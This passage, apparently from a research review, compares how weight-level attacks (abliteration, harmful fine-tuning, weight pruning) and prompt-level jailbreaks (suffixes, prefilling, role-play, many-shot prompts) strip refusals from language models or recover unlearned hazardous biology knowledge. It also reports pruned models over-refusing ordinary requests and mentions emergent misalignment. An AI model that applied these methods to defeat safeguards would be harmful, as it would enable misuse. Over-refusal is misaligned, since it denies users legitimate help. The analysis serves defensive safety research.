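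Much of the damage may come from the learning rate Kabir and Tiganj used for supervised fine-tuning, which was 100 times the rate they used for reinforcement learning. They used optimisers from the Adam family, which rescale each gradient so that the size of an update depends mostly on the learning rate. A supervised update could therefore move a weight about 100 times as far. A supervised attack with a lower learning rate might have reached the same harmfulness with far less damage, so the comparison is better evidence about these training runs than about supervised learning in general.

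Halloran (2026) found the same ordering with milder damage in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*. The study attacked six models of 4 to 14 billion parameters with abliteration and with a form of fine-tuning that pairs jailbreak phrases with harmful answers. Fine-tuning reduced performance on seven benchmarks by an average of 13.4%, and abliteration reduced it by 2.2%. Fine-tuning also raised the share of summaries that contradicted their source by an average of 41.2 percentage points, while abliteration lowered it slightly. Most of the fine-tuning data was harmless passages from books, which don't teach a model to follow instructions, and this may account for part of the loss.

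The difference affects what an attacker gains. Halloran had each attacked model write jailbreak prompts against other models. Abliteration raised their success rate in all twelve comparisons with the original model, and fine-tuning lowered it in six.

The harmfulness score may also be too high for a badly damaged model. The supervised Llama scored above 4.8 for harmfulness on direct requests but solved no programming problems. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that automatic judges can overrate the harmfulness of models fine-tuned after researchers had pruned the weights behind harmful output, because the replies sometimes look like harmful answers but contain nothing usable. Kabir and Tiganj's judge, GPT-4o-mini, could have made the same mistake.

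### Models that resist abliteration

Abliteration and fine-tuning also work better on different models. In Halloran's tests of six models, abliteration lowered refusals more in three and fine-tuning did in the other three. The contrast was sharpest in a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which refused 81.2% of harmful requests before the attacks, 70.6% after abliteration, and 34.8% after fine-tuning. Abliteration was the stronger attack on the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 9.9% of requests after abliteration and 24.9% after fine-tuning.

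Refusal in the reasoning model may depend on several directions, which would be consistent with Wollschläger and colleagues' experiments, or on the reasoning the model writes before answering. Halloran's method might also have picked a poor direction for that model. Refusal rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The effect of abliteration also depends on how a model learned to refuse. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) abliterated several versions of a small model that differed in the safety measures in their pretraining data. Versions that combined several measures, such as rephrasing data and adding safety tags, still refused most harmful prompts afterwards. The ordinary version and two larger models with conventional safety training refused much less often than before. The test used only 50 harmful prompts per model, but the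 drop in these models was clear. The single-direction account therefore fits some kinds of safety training better than others.

### Judging a request as harmful and answering it anyway

Kabir and Tiganj asked the attacked models to judge harmful requests instead of answering them. The models rated how far each request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer would be to contain usable harmful guidance. The models chose from lettered options, and Kabir and Tiganj took the ratings from the probabilities they gave to those letters.

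The models attacked through reinforcement learning rated the requests almost exactly as the original models did, but complied with them when asked directly. The ratings from models attacked through supervised fine-tuning fell sharply. Abliteration lowered the ratings somewhat in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama.

The collapse in the supervised models is hard to interpret. Both had lost most of their ability to follow exact instructions, so they may have failed because they couldn't choose a letter, regardless of what they represented about the request. The probes in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* suggest that supervised training can leave information about the request in place, though that paper studied other models and training data.

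The difference between the abliterated models seems more reliable, because it also appears on ToxiGen, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell hateful statements from harmless ones. Abliteration cut Qwen's score from 83.4 to 68.4 but Llama's only from 84.9 to 83.0. Erasing the refusal direction in Qwen may also have removed some of what the model uses to judge harm. If so, the refusal and harm directions would overlap more in Qwen than in Llama, but Kabir and Tiganj didn't measure the overlap.

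They also asked the models about their own behaviour, but the answers were unreliable. Attacked versions of Qwen generally rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests. The original Llama, which does refuse them, described itself as more likely than a typical assistant to comply.

The next test was a short instruction to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. If an attacked model can still judge harm, this reminder might bring refusals back. Kabir and Tiganj report that it works on models attacked through reinforcement learning and that supervised models resist it. For Llama, the two versions of their study give very different scores:

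| Llama-3.1-8B, harmfulness out of 5 | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, earlier version | 4.98 | 2.56 |
| Supervised, earlier version | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Reinforcement learning, revised version | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Supervised, revised version | 4.9 | 2.5 |

In the revised version, the reminder worked about as well on the supervised Llama as on the reinforcement-learning one, so the claim that supervised fine-tuning makes a model resist reflection does not hold for Llama. The earlier Qwen results do support the claim. The supervised model's score fell only from 4.54 to 4.29, while the reinforcement-learning model's fell from 4.99 to 1.53. But one model family is weak evidence for a general claim, and the reversal between versions suggests that the supervised result depends heavily on the details of training.

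The revised Llama score also counts against the view that supervised training erased the model's awareness of harm. A few sentences of instruction halved its harmfulness, which would be odd if the model no longer linked harmful requests to refusal internally. But a badly damaged model might also score low because the longer prompt confused it, and reading the replies would help distinguish the two explanations.

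### How far the activations moved

To compare whole sets of activations, Kabir and Tiganj used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which asks whether two models treat the same prompts as similar to one another. For each model, subtract the average activation across all prompts, then take the dot product of the activations for every pair of prompts i and j. This gives one table of similarities per model, K for the original and L for the attacked one. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

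CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / ( √ΣKᵢⱼ² · √ΣLᵢⱼ² )

where each sum runs over all pairs. A value of 1 means that the prompts have the same pattern of similarities in both models.

An example with invented numbers shows what CKA can and can't detect. Suppose each activation is a single number, and four prompts, two harmful and then two harmless, give 1, 1, −1, −1 in the original model. If an attack changes the values to 1, −1, 1, −1, prompts of the same kind no longer resemble each other, and CKA is 0. If it changes them to −1, −1, 1, 1, CKA is 1 because the pattern of similarities is the same, even though every harmful prompt now has the value that a harmless one used to have, which could switch refusal off completely. CKA also ignores a shift that is equal for all prompts, because it subtracts the average first.

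By this measure, reinforcement learning left the models closest to the originals, with most of the change in later layers. Supervised fine-tuning moved the activations furthest in both families. Abliterated Qwen resembled the reinforcement-learning model until the deeper layers, but abliterated Llama diverged from the original much earlier. A second measure of similarity gave the same overall ordering.

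The supervised result is what one would expect from models that had forgotten how to do arithmetic. The reinforcement-learning result is more informative because it shows that a model can become almost fully compliant while organising requests much as before. The refusal direction may have lost its old effect, though, since CKA would not detect a rotation of the entire space.

Kabir and Tiganj measured the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the original model's refusal direction. Abliteration nearly removed the gap, as expected, since it is designed to remove that direction. Reinforcement learning preserved far more of the gap than supervised fine-tuning did.

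### Restoring the refusal direction

The most direct test of the mechanism is to put the refusal signal back. Kabir and Tiganj ran the same prompt through the original and the attacked model, measured the component of each activation along the refusal direction r, and moved the attacked model's component towards the original value:

x′ = x + λ(a_original − a_attacked)r

x is the attacked model's activation, and each a is the component along r. With λ = 1, the attacked model gets exactly the original component, and with λ above 1 it gets more. The paper reports the best result for each model across a range of layers and strengths, with random directions as controls.

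The repair restored refusal strongly in the abliterated models, partly in the reinforcement-learning models, and essentially not at all in the supervised ones. The ordering was the same in both families.

The strong repair of abliterated models is close to what the mathematics requires, since the edit removes one component and the repair puts it back. The repair should also last, because an edited matrix W′ can't write along r in either direction, so later layers can't cancel what the experimenter has added, as they can in the other two kinds of model. The result confirms that the rest of the abliterated model still responds to the refusal signal, but the method makes abliterated models easier to repair than the other two kinds.

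The partial repair after reinforcement learning is also hard to interpret because these models had kept much of the refusal signal, which left little to restore. If the original component were 4 and the attacked one 3, a repair with λ = 1 would add only 1. A larger λ would push the model towards refusal in general, which can make even an unattacked model refuse harmless requests. Kabir and Tiganj measured recovery on harmful requests, so we can't tell from their repair scores how much of the recovery came from such a push. The result does suggest that reinforcement learning changed how later layers use the signal, since a model with a largely intact signal complied anyway.

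The supervised models still complied, even though they had lost more of the signal and therefore received a larger correction. Leong and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that steering attacked models towards refusal would work poorly, because the upper layers override signals from earlier ones. The same failure would occur if g, the toy example's weight for the refusal signal, had fallen, if the refusal process were spread over several directions, or if the model were generally damaged.

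Refusal may still be recoverable after a repair along one direction fails. Kwon found that prefilled models recovered much better when the repair used the model's whole refusing state, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* recovered most of the preference for refusal in a harmlessly fine-tuned model by copying a full activation. Neither study used a model trained on harmful examples. Kabir and Tiganj's failed repair is good evidence that the damage in their supervised models goes beyond a missing component along r, but weaker evidence that the damage is broad, distributed drift, as they describe it.

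Kabir and Tiganj ran each attack once on each of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The repair ordering was the same in both model families, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Finer differences, such as the size of the partial repair, could easily change with another random seed or more closely matched learning rates.

### Matching weight-level attacks with prompt-level ones

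Three kinds of measurement can link these results to those for jailbreak prompts: whether the model still recognises harm, whether the refusal signal at the end of the prompt survives, and whether restoring that signal makes the model refuse again. The closest matches are tentative because the studies used different models and tokens.

| Weight-level attack | Harm recognition | Refusal signal | Repair along the refusal direction | Closest prompt-level attack |
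|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration | Mostly kept, weaker in Qwen | Removed | Strong | Adversarial suffix |
| Reinforcement learning | Kept | Largely kept | Partial | Prefilling |
| Identity training | Kept | Apparently kept | Not tested | Prefilling |
| Supervised training on harmful answers | Decodable, but may move | Ranges from unchanged to much reduced | None | No close match |

Abliteration resembles an adversarial suffix and the kind of role-play that leaves harm recognition intact. In each case, the model can still recognize harm, but the signal that should lead to refusal is weak. Ball and colleagues restored refusals under every jailbreak they tried by subtracting jailbreak vectors, which is consistent with this resemblance. But a suffix draws attention heads away from the request, and the model refuses normally when the next prompt has no suffix, whereas abliteration stops the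 network from writing the refusal signal for any prompt.

Reinforcement learning looks more like prefilling. Both attacks leave the model's representation of the request largely unchanged, and a cue in the text can bring back refusals. Re-inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn restored refusals after prefilling, and the safety reminder restored them in the reinforcement-learning models. The PAIR prompts that left the refusal signal active may also resemble reinforcement learning, although they lowered the harm reading in *HARC*'s measurements. The two attacks still cause compliance differently, because a prefilling attacker supplies the compliant opening, while a retrained model generates its own.

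Measurements suggest that identity training works more like prefilling than like a role-play jailbreak, although role-play also gives the model a persona. Leong and colleagues computed their harm direction at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly reflect refusal. The signal that survived identity training was therefore probably close to the refusal signal. A persona learned in training thus seems to act after the refusal signal has formed, whereas *HARC* found that the role-play prompt DAN lowers that signal. Identity training also teaches the model to open its replies with a set self-introduction, which may work like a prefill that the model writes for itself. No one has tested this by blocking attention to the introduction.

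No prompt jailbreak closely matches supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers. Persuasive prompts can lower the measured harm signal, but fine-tuned models can keep a harm signal that new probes detect almost perfectly. An adversarial suffix weakens the refusal signal, but the supervised models didn't recover when Kabir and Tiganj restored that signal. These models also abandon refusals they have already begun. This resembles Lyu and colleagues' attack, which inserts harmful text in the middle of a refusal, but the fine-tuned models do it without inserted text. Of the weight-level attacks measured so far, supervised fine-tuning gives the best evidence against a shared mechanism, provided that gentler training produces the same failures.

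## Prompt and weight attacks applied to the same model

Applying both kinds of attack to one model avoids the mismatches between separate studies. Orgad, Wei and colleagues did this in April 2026, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They looked for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once an attack has defeated refusal, rather than studying how each attack defeats it. If all attacks depend on those weights, removing them should stop both prompt and weight attacks.

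### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues worked mainly with the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They first removed each model's refusals by setting selected weights to zero, a weight-level attack similar in effect to abliteration. They then collected the model's answers to 412 AdvBench requests. For each prompt and answer they computed the loss L = −log p(answer | prompt), which is high when the model finds the answer unlikely. Each weight W has a score

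I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

averaged over the answers.

Setting W to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about −W · ∂L/∂W, which is −I(W). For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 would score −0.1. Removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10% less likely. A negative score therefore marks a weight that helps produce the harmful answer, and a positive score marks one that suppresses it. The size of the score alone would not distinguish the two.

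Many weights that help produce harmful answers also help produce any other answer. Orgad and colleagues therefore scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions as well, this time ignoring the sign, since a weight with a large effect in either direction is worth protecting. They pruned (set to zero) only the weights that ranked near the top for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones.

This removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the parameters, at most about 80,000 of Llama's 8 billion. In Llama, the top group for harmful answers was 0.004% of the weights, so the exclusion seems to have kept most of the candidates from being removed. Most of the weights that matter for harmful answers apparently matter for ordinary ones too, and the study is about the few that don't.

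Three controls suggest that the remaining weights have a distinct role in harmful answers. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size changed nothing. Pruning the next-highest-scoring group reduced harmful answers less. When Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual recall, they couldn't remove trivia knowledge without reducing harmful answers roughly in proportion, so the method doesn't cleanly separate every ability.

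General ability mostly survived the pruning, with the largest drop on tests of following instructions.

### One pruned model under many attacks

Orgad and colleagues graded replies with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives 0 to a refusal or a useless reply and 1 to a specific, usable harmful one. Pruning sharply lowered all three models' scores on HEx-PHI requests with no attack, with prefilling, with refusal removed, and with both attacks combined.

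They then tried five more attacks. The table shows the score before and after pruning, and a dash marks an attack that failed on the original model. "Many examples" is a prompt that opens with 256 invented exchanges in which the assistant complies.

| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Translation with role-play | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
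| Encoded request | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Many examples | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

The weights to prune were chosen using answers from models attacked through their weights, yet pruning them nearly eliminated harmful answers under the suffix and the translated role-play prompts. This is the best evidence so far that both kinds of attack depend on some of the same parts of a model.

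The prompt full of examples is an exception in Llama. With 16 examples, the pruned model scored 0.245 and the original 0.218, so pruning didn't help. Llama can therefore produce some harmful text without the pruned weights, possibly by following the pattern of the examples, which contain hundreds of harmful exchanges.

Pruning also worked less well against fine-tuning than against most prompts. Harmless fine-tuning brought the 32-billion-parameter Qwen back to about two-thirds of its unpruned score. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful answers in all three pruned models. The recovery was only partial on a stricter test, in which a judge model rated how useful each reply would be to a malicious user. After the same training, unpruned models had a median rating of 9 out of 10, and pruned models were rated lower.

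Prompts and fine-tuning differ here because a prompt can't change a weight that has been set to zero, while training can change it or teach the model to use other weights instead. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the knowledge survived pruning, which disrupted only the model's ability to express it. But because they pruned before fine-tuning, their experiment doesn't show whether a harmfully fine-tuned model that was never pruned relies on these weights. Fine-tuning first and then pruning the same weights would test this more directly.

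### Transfer between types of harm

Orgad and colleagues tested whether the pruned weights were separate sets, one for each kind of harmful content. They chose weights using a single category of harm, such as malware, and measured the effect of pruning them on another category. They excluded requests that belonged to both, such as writing malware that steals personal data. Pruning the weights chosen from malware requests also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and nearly every other pairing gave a similar result. The sets chosen from different categories overlapped considerably with each other but had almost no overlap with weights for trivia questions.

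An attack that works on many topics doesn't need a separate way of producing each kind of answer. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions differ more between categories than refusal directions do, so a model may recognise different harms in partly different ways and still use shared weights to write about them.

### Refusing and generating come apart

Orgad and colleagues found that damaging a model's ability to answer harmful requests spares its ability to refuse them, and vice versa. Neurologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Pruning the weights for harmful answers lowered Llama's harmfulness under prefilling from 0.55 to 0.04, while its refusal rate on plain requests rose from 85% to 99%. Pruning weights that matter for refusal lowered the refusal rate to 6%, and the model then wrote harmful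 answers with an average score of 0.73.

The two abilities also differ in how widely they are spread across layers. Pruning refusal weights in only five to seven consecutive layers had as much effect as pruning them throughout the network. For harmful answers, no block of half the layers was enough in either Qwen model, and in Llama it took 16 of the 32 layers.

Orgad and colleagues compared two ways of pruning refusal out of a model, one targeting weights that support refusals and the other targeting weights that suppress harmful answers. Both removed most refusals in Llama, but the two sets of weights overlapped by only 0.02%. So two closely related attacks on a model's weights don't necessarily damage the same part of the refusal process.

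The claim that pruned models still understand harm needs more qualification. With a prefilled opening, the pruned Llama called every harmful request harmful, but it also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. The scores for its explanations of why a request was harmful fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5, and Qwen 14B's fell from 5.0 to 3.9. The prefilled opening was necessary because the pruned models often refused even to judge or explain a request.

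The pruned models also refused ordinary requests more often. On harmless questions about financial advice, a topic close to some that models learn to refuse, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models mostly answered, but the 14-billion-parameter one opened with an apology 73% of the time, which it never did before pruning. As Orgad and colleagues acknowledge, some of the pruned weights must normally limit refusal.

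### Disabling refusal and producing harm

These results support a distinction that the four senses of "the same mechanism" leave out. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(no refusal) × P(harmful answer | no refusal)

An attack mainly raises the first factor, and suffixes, abliteration and prefilling each do so differently. The second factor depends on the mechanisms the model uses to write the answer. Attacks could therefore disable refusal in unrelated ways and still rely on the same mechanisms to produce the harmful text.

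Over-refusal complicates the evidence because pruning lowers both factors. Under prefilling, Llama refused 35% of AdvBench requests before pruning and 59% after. The near-zero scores under the suffix and role-play prompts may therefore come largely from the model refusing again, and would then be weak evidence about how it writes harmful text.

Removing refusal and prefilling the reply together should hold the first factor near 1, so this combination gives the fairest test of the second. On the AdvBench requests that Orgad and colleagues had set aside for tuning, pruning lowered scores sharply under this combination. Llama's score fell from 0.79 to about 0.14, and those of the two Qwen models fell from about 0.65 to 0.06 or less, while scores on trivia questions fell by at most 5 percentage points. The drops were smaller on HEx-PHI, where pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35 and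 the pruned Qwen 32B still scored 0.46. Two of the four pruned replies that the paper prints from this test also read like garbled refusals, and one of them keeps repeating that it does not advise on the topic. The shared machinery is therefore probably real, but removing it leaves a good deal of harmful ability in place.

Orgad and colleagues claim that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient. A model that keeps only those weights collapses, because writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, facts and everything else needed for ordinary writing. "Necessary" is too strong if taken literally, since the models could still write some harmful answers without those weights.

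Finding that a component is necessary for different attacks is also only weak evidence that they share a mechanism. Every successful jailbreak ends in harmful text, so any component needed to produce harmful text will be necessary for all of them, even if they bypass the model's safeguards in different ways.

A stronger test would use each attack's answers to select a separate set of weights. If the sets for harmful fine-tuning and a suffix attack were nearly the same, the two attacks would have more in common than their end result. Orgad and colleagues compared types of harm in this way, but not attacks.

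The internal mechanism also seems to depend on how a model was trained. When the reply was prefilled, pruning cut harmfulness by up to 92% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and by up to 48% in its base version, with the same limit on lost trivia performance. In OLMo-3, with refusal removed, the reply prefilled and larger trivia losses allowed, the best cut was 39% after supervised training and 94% after preference training. Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment training gathers the weights for harmful answers into a small, separable group, but note that confirming this would require a controlled training experiment.

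Model size also matters, because they found no separable group in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Kwon ran most of the prefilling experiments on that model, so the most detailed causal evidence about prefilling comes from a model where this account doesn't apply.

### Other comparisons on one model

*PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, corrupting a tiny part of the weights left activity along the refusal direction near normal, whereas an adversarial suffix lowered it. This fits the fine-tuned row of the toy example, though the paper measured only one averaged direction.

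*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning reinforced each other in versions of GPT-4 and other commercial models. Prompts that worked better alone also tended to work better in the combined attack. Murphy and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of vulnerability are linked, but caution that they had few data points.

Two attacks can reinforce each other whether they act on the same variable or on different ones, so reinforcement doesn't show whether their mechanisms are the same. In the toy example, a model refuses when g·p is above 2. Suppose g starts at 1 and p at 4. A weak suffix that lowers p to 3 gives a product of 3, and light fine-tuning that lowers g to 0.6 gives 2.4, so the model refuses under either attack alone. Together they give 1.8, and the model complies. Two attacks that each lower p by 1.2 produce the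 same pattern, with a product of 2.8 under one and 1.6 under both.

Fine-tuning and role-play prompts may share one internal feature. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving poor medical advice, misbehaves much more broadly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature, the sparse-autoencoder feature that most strongly steered the original model towards misalignment. This feature was also active on jailbreak prompts, and was most active on prompts that try to change the model's understanding of the assistant's character.

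That would be a variable shared by both attacks, but emergent misalignment differs from complying with harmful requests. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for harmful answers and then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, emergent misalignment fell only in some cases. Pruning weights chosen for emergent misalignment itself reduced it in every case.

In *TrojanPraise*, Xie, Song and Luo (2026) came closer to directly comparing prompts and fine-tuning. They trained two kinds of probe on Llama-2-7B. One estimates the model's "attitude", meaning whether it treats a request as dangerous, and the other its "knowledge", meaning whether it still represents the concept the request names. They used these probes to score 20 AdvBench requests without an attack, under three prompt-level attacks, and after their own fine-tuning attack.

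Every failed prompt attack had a high danger score, and nonsensical replies coincided with low knowledge scores. Successful prompt and weight attacks fell in the same region, with low danger scores and high knowledge scores.

The agreement results partly from the choice of measurement, because Xie and colleagues read the last layer at the last token of the prompt, where any successful attack is likely to change the reading. Two attacks can also produce the same pair of scores while moving the activations in quite different directions.

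### The comparison nobody has published

No published study appears to compare how harmful fine-tuning and jailbreak prompts shift a model's activations. Ball and colleagues compared prompts with one another, and Kabir and Tiganj compared weight-level attacks with one another. Coalson and colleagues measured a suffix alongside two weight edits, neither of which was fine-tuning.

The basic experiment is simple. Take a set of harmful requests x, a jailbreak J, and a fine-tuned copy of the model. At one layer and one token, compute

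s_J = mean over x of [h₀(J(x)) − h₀(x)]

s_F = mean over x of [h_F(x) − h₀(x)]

where h₀ is the original model's activation and h_F is the fine-tuned model's. Then take the cosine similarity of the two shifts.

This number could mislead on its own because each shift includes changes unrelated to refusal. A jailbreak adds text to the request, and fine-tuning causes general drift. Subtracting the shifts measured on harmless requests removes much of this. Suppose that activations have two components, the refusal direction and one other, and that the jailbreak moves harmful requests by (−3, −4) and harmless ones by (0, −4), while fine-tuning moves them by (−3, 5) and (0, 5). The raw shifts on harmful requests have a cosine of −0.38, so the attacks appear to have little in common. After subtraction, both shifts are (−3, 0) and their cosine is 1.

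The subtraction can also hide an effect, because it would cancel a uniform shift, such as one that identity training may cause, even if that shift produced the compliance. Experimenters should report results with and without the subtraction.

The choice of layer and direction also matters. Layer 27 would suit Llama-3.1-8B because the harm and refusal directions that *HARC* measured are easy to tell apart there. However, according to *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), fine-tuning can change the layer and token at which the standard search finds the refusal direction.

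The original model's refusal direction may still work when a search finds the fine-tuned model's direction in a different layer. In a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on medical data, writing the original direction into that layer cut the success of suffix attacks by about 87%. The experiment should therefore use both the original direction and one found afresh in the fine-tuned model.

Similar shifts would only be a correlation, so the next step is to test each shift on the other model. The first test is to add s_F to the original model while it reads plain harmful requests and check whether it complies. The second is to subtract s_J from the fine-tuned model and check whether it refuses. In the toy example, the fine-tuned model would still comply, because fine-tuning lowered g and subtracting s_J repairs only p. Both tests need random vectors and harmless requests as controls.

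Both attacks should be weak enough to fail on about half of the requests, so that the experimenter can compare successes with failures under the same attack. Light fine-tuning would also avoid the general damage that made Kabir and Tiganj's supervised models hard to interpret. For prefilling, the experimenter would have to measure at the tokens of the reply instead.

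## Attack success compared across many models

If fine-tuning and jailbreak prompts exploit the same weakness, models that are vulnerable to one should be vulnerable to the other. Researchers can test this without looking inside any model, by attacking many models in both ways and checking whether the success rates are correlated. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) did this with 65 models, but most of its evidence concerns models trained to forget something rather than models trained to refuse.

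### Recovering forgotten biology

All 65 models began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to train copies to forget hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints from each method and added one model that another group had released. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The original model scored 0.70, and guessing gives 0.25. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised a model's score.

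Five of the attacks were prompt-level. Four searched automatically for text that raised the score, and the fifth used a prompt written by a person. The other six, which Che and colleagues call tampering attacks, changed the model's activations or weights. Two added disturbances to the activations, one pruned weights, and one fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text. The last two, called "biology fine-tuning" here, fine-tuned the model on biology papers, some of them harmless. One adjusted all the weights, and the other adjusted only a small added set.

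An unlearned model should lose the hazardous knowledge and keep everything else, so Che and colleagues scored each one by

S = (drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in general ability) / (0.70 − 0.25)

A test of longer written answers makes up half of the general-ability measure. Representation rerouting trains the model to process hazardous text along new directions. It cut accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by about 0.01, so S = 0.43 / 0.45, or 0.96. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. It cut accuracy by 0.42 but also cut general ability by 0.38, so S is only 0.09.

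The table gives the highest-scoring checkpoint from each method. The middle columns show accuracy on the forgotten material, where lower means better forgetting.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
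| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Tampering recovered most of the lost accuracy for every method except TAR, and TAR's resistance means little because the model could barely write. The results give mixed support to the idea that both kinds of attack exploit the same weakness. Both raised accuracy the most for ELM, as the idea predicts. But representation rerouting was more resistant than RMU to prompts and less resistant to tampering.

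For each model, Che and colleagues also compared the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks with the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning matched or beat the prompt on 64 of the 65 models. They repeated the comparison with a prompt attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute that only the co-authors affiliated with the institute could see. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. On another unlearning benchmark, *UnlearningSoup* (2026) likewise found relearning much more aggressive than prompt-based attacks.

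This makes fine-tuning a useful cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might achieve. But it is weak evidence about mechanism, because a stronger attack could be exploiting the same weakness more thoroughly or a different one.

### Which attacks succeed on the same models

The five prompt attacks tended to succeed on the same models. The correlation between any two of them across the 65 models ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. The tampering attacks correlated less strongly with one another and with the prompt attacks.

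Che and colleagues summarised these relationships with principal component analysis. They made a table of accuracy gains with a row for each model and a column for each attack, and looked for the few combinations of columns that account for most of the differences between rows. They weighted each model by its score S, so models that had forgotten little or lost their general ability counted for less. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation across the 11 attacks, and they infer that the attacks exploit models through related mechanisms.

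That inference is weak, because a component can account for a large share of the variation just by following one attack whose results vary widely. Suppose two attacks succeed independently of each other, and their gains have standard deviations of 15 and 3 percentage points. The variances are 225 and 9, so a single component accounts for 225/234, or 96%, of the total. Che and colleagues centred the gains but don't describe rescaling them to equal spread. Biology fine-tuning produced some of the largest gains, so it may dominate the components. The five prompt attacks also gave such similar results that they add few dimensions.

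The first component separates biology fine-tuning from all the other attacks. When Che and colleagues clustered the attacks by their correlations, fine-tuning unrelated to biology and pruning were grouped with gradient-free prompt attacks. The two forms of biology fine-tuning differed from each other more than the prompt attacks differed from the attacks on activations.

Attack success didn't divide neatly by whether an attack changes a model's weights. Pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated data, which disturb a model without targeting the forgotten material, worked on roughly the same models as simple prompts. Training on biology followed a different pattern. In discussing the correlations, Che and colleagues suggest that tampering works "through different mechanisms than input-space attacks", which is hard to reconcile with their interpretation of the components.

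They also tried to use a model's results under a few attacks to predict the worst result that other, prompt-based attacks would produce on it. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was r = 0.77 without tampering attacks and r = 0.83 with them. The predictions were for unlearning methods left out of the fitting, which made the test harder.

But they report the best set of predictors from each pool, and one pool offers far more sets to choose from. With one prompt attack held out, the remaining five form 5 sets of four, while adding six tampering attacks gives 330. The best of 330 sets will usually look better than the best of 5, even if the extra attacks have no predictive value. Similarly, the five best sets of three attacks each contained a tampering attack, but so do 200 of the 220 possible sets. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve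 predictions of the average prompt attack.

### Why correlated success doesn't settle the mechanism

Two attacks can succeed on the same models because some models are easier to attack in general. Suppose that the gains from two attacks are

G₁ = D + E₁ and G₂ = D + E₂

where D is how easy the model is to attack by any route, and E₁ and E₂ are unrelated quirks of each attack with equal variance. The correlation between the gains is

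Var(D) / (Var(D) + Var(E))

If Var(D) = 4 and Var(E) = 1, the correlation is 0.8, even though nothing specific links the attacks.

In the unlearning experiment, D could simply reflect how much knowledge a model has hidden. An early checkpoint has unlearned little, so no attack can recover much from it, while a later checkpoint from the same run has more for every attack to recover. Weighting by S reduces the influence of early checkpoints but doesn't remove the problem. The eight checkpoints from each method also resemble one another, so the study has far fewer than 65 independent models. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and use their p-values only as a rough guide.

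A better test would hold D fixed by comparing models that have forgotten equal amounts. In the example, only E₁ and E₂ would then vary, and the correlation would drop to zero. If the correlation stayed high among real models, a shared weakness would be a more plausible explanation. Che and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they tested whether tampering results on WMDP-Bio predicted scores on another biology test from the UK institute. After they accounted for the models' ordinary WMDP-Bio scores, most of the correlations were weak. They released 64 of the models, so others could make the same adjustment for the attacks.

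General ease of attack (D) can't explain all of the results, though. If D were the only factor, the success of biology fine-tuning would correlate with that of the prompt attacks about as well as they correlate with one another. Its correlation with them is weaker, and this is better evidence that the attacks differ than the high correlations are that they share a mechanism.

### Forgetting and refusing

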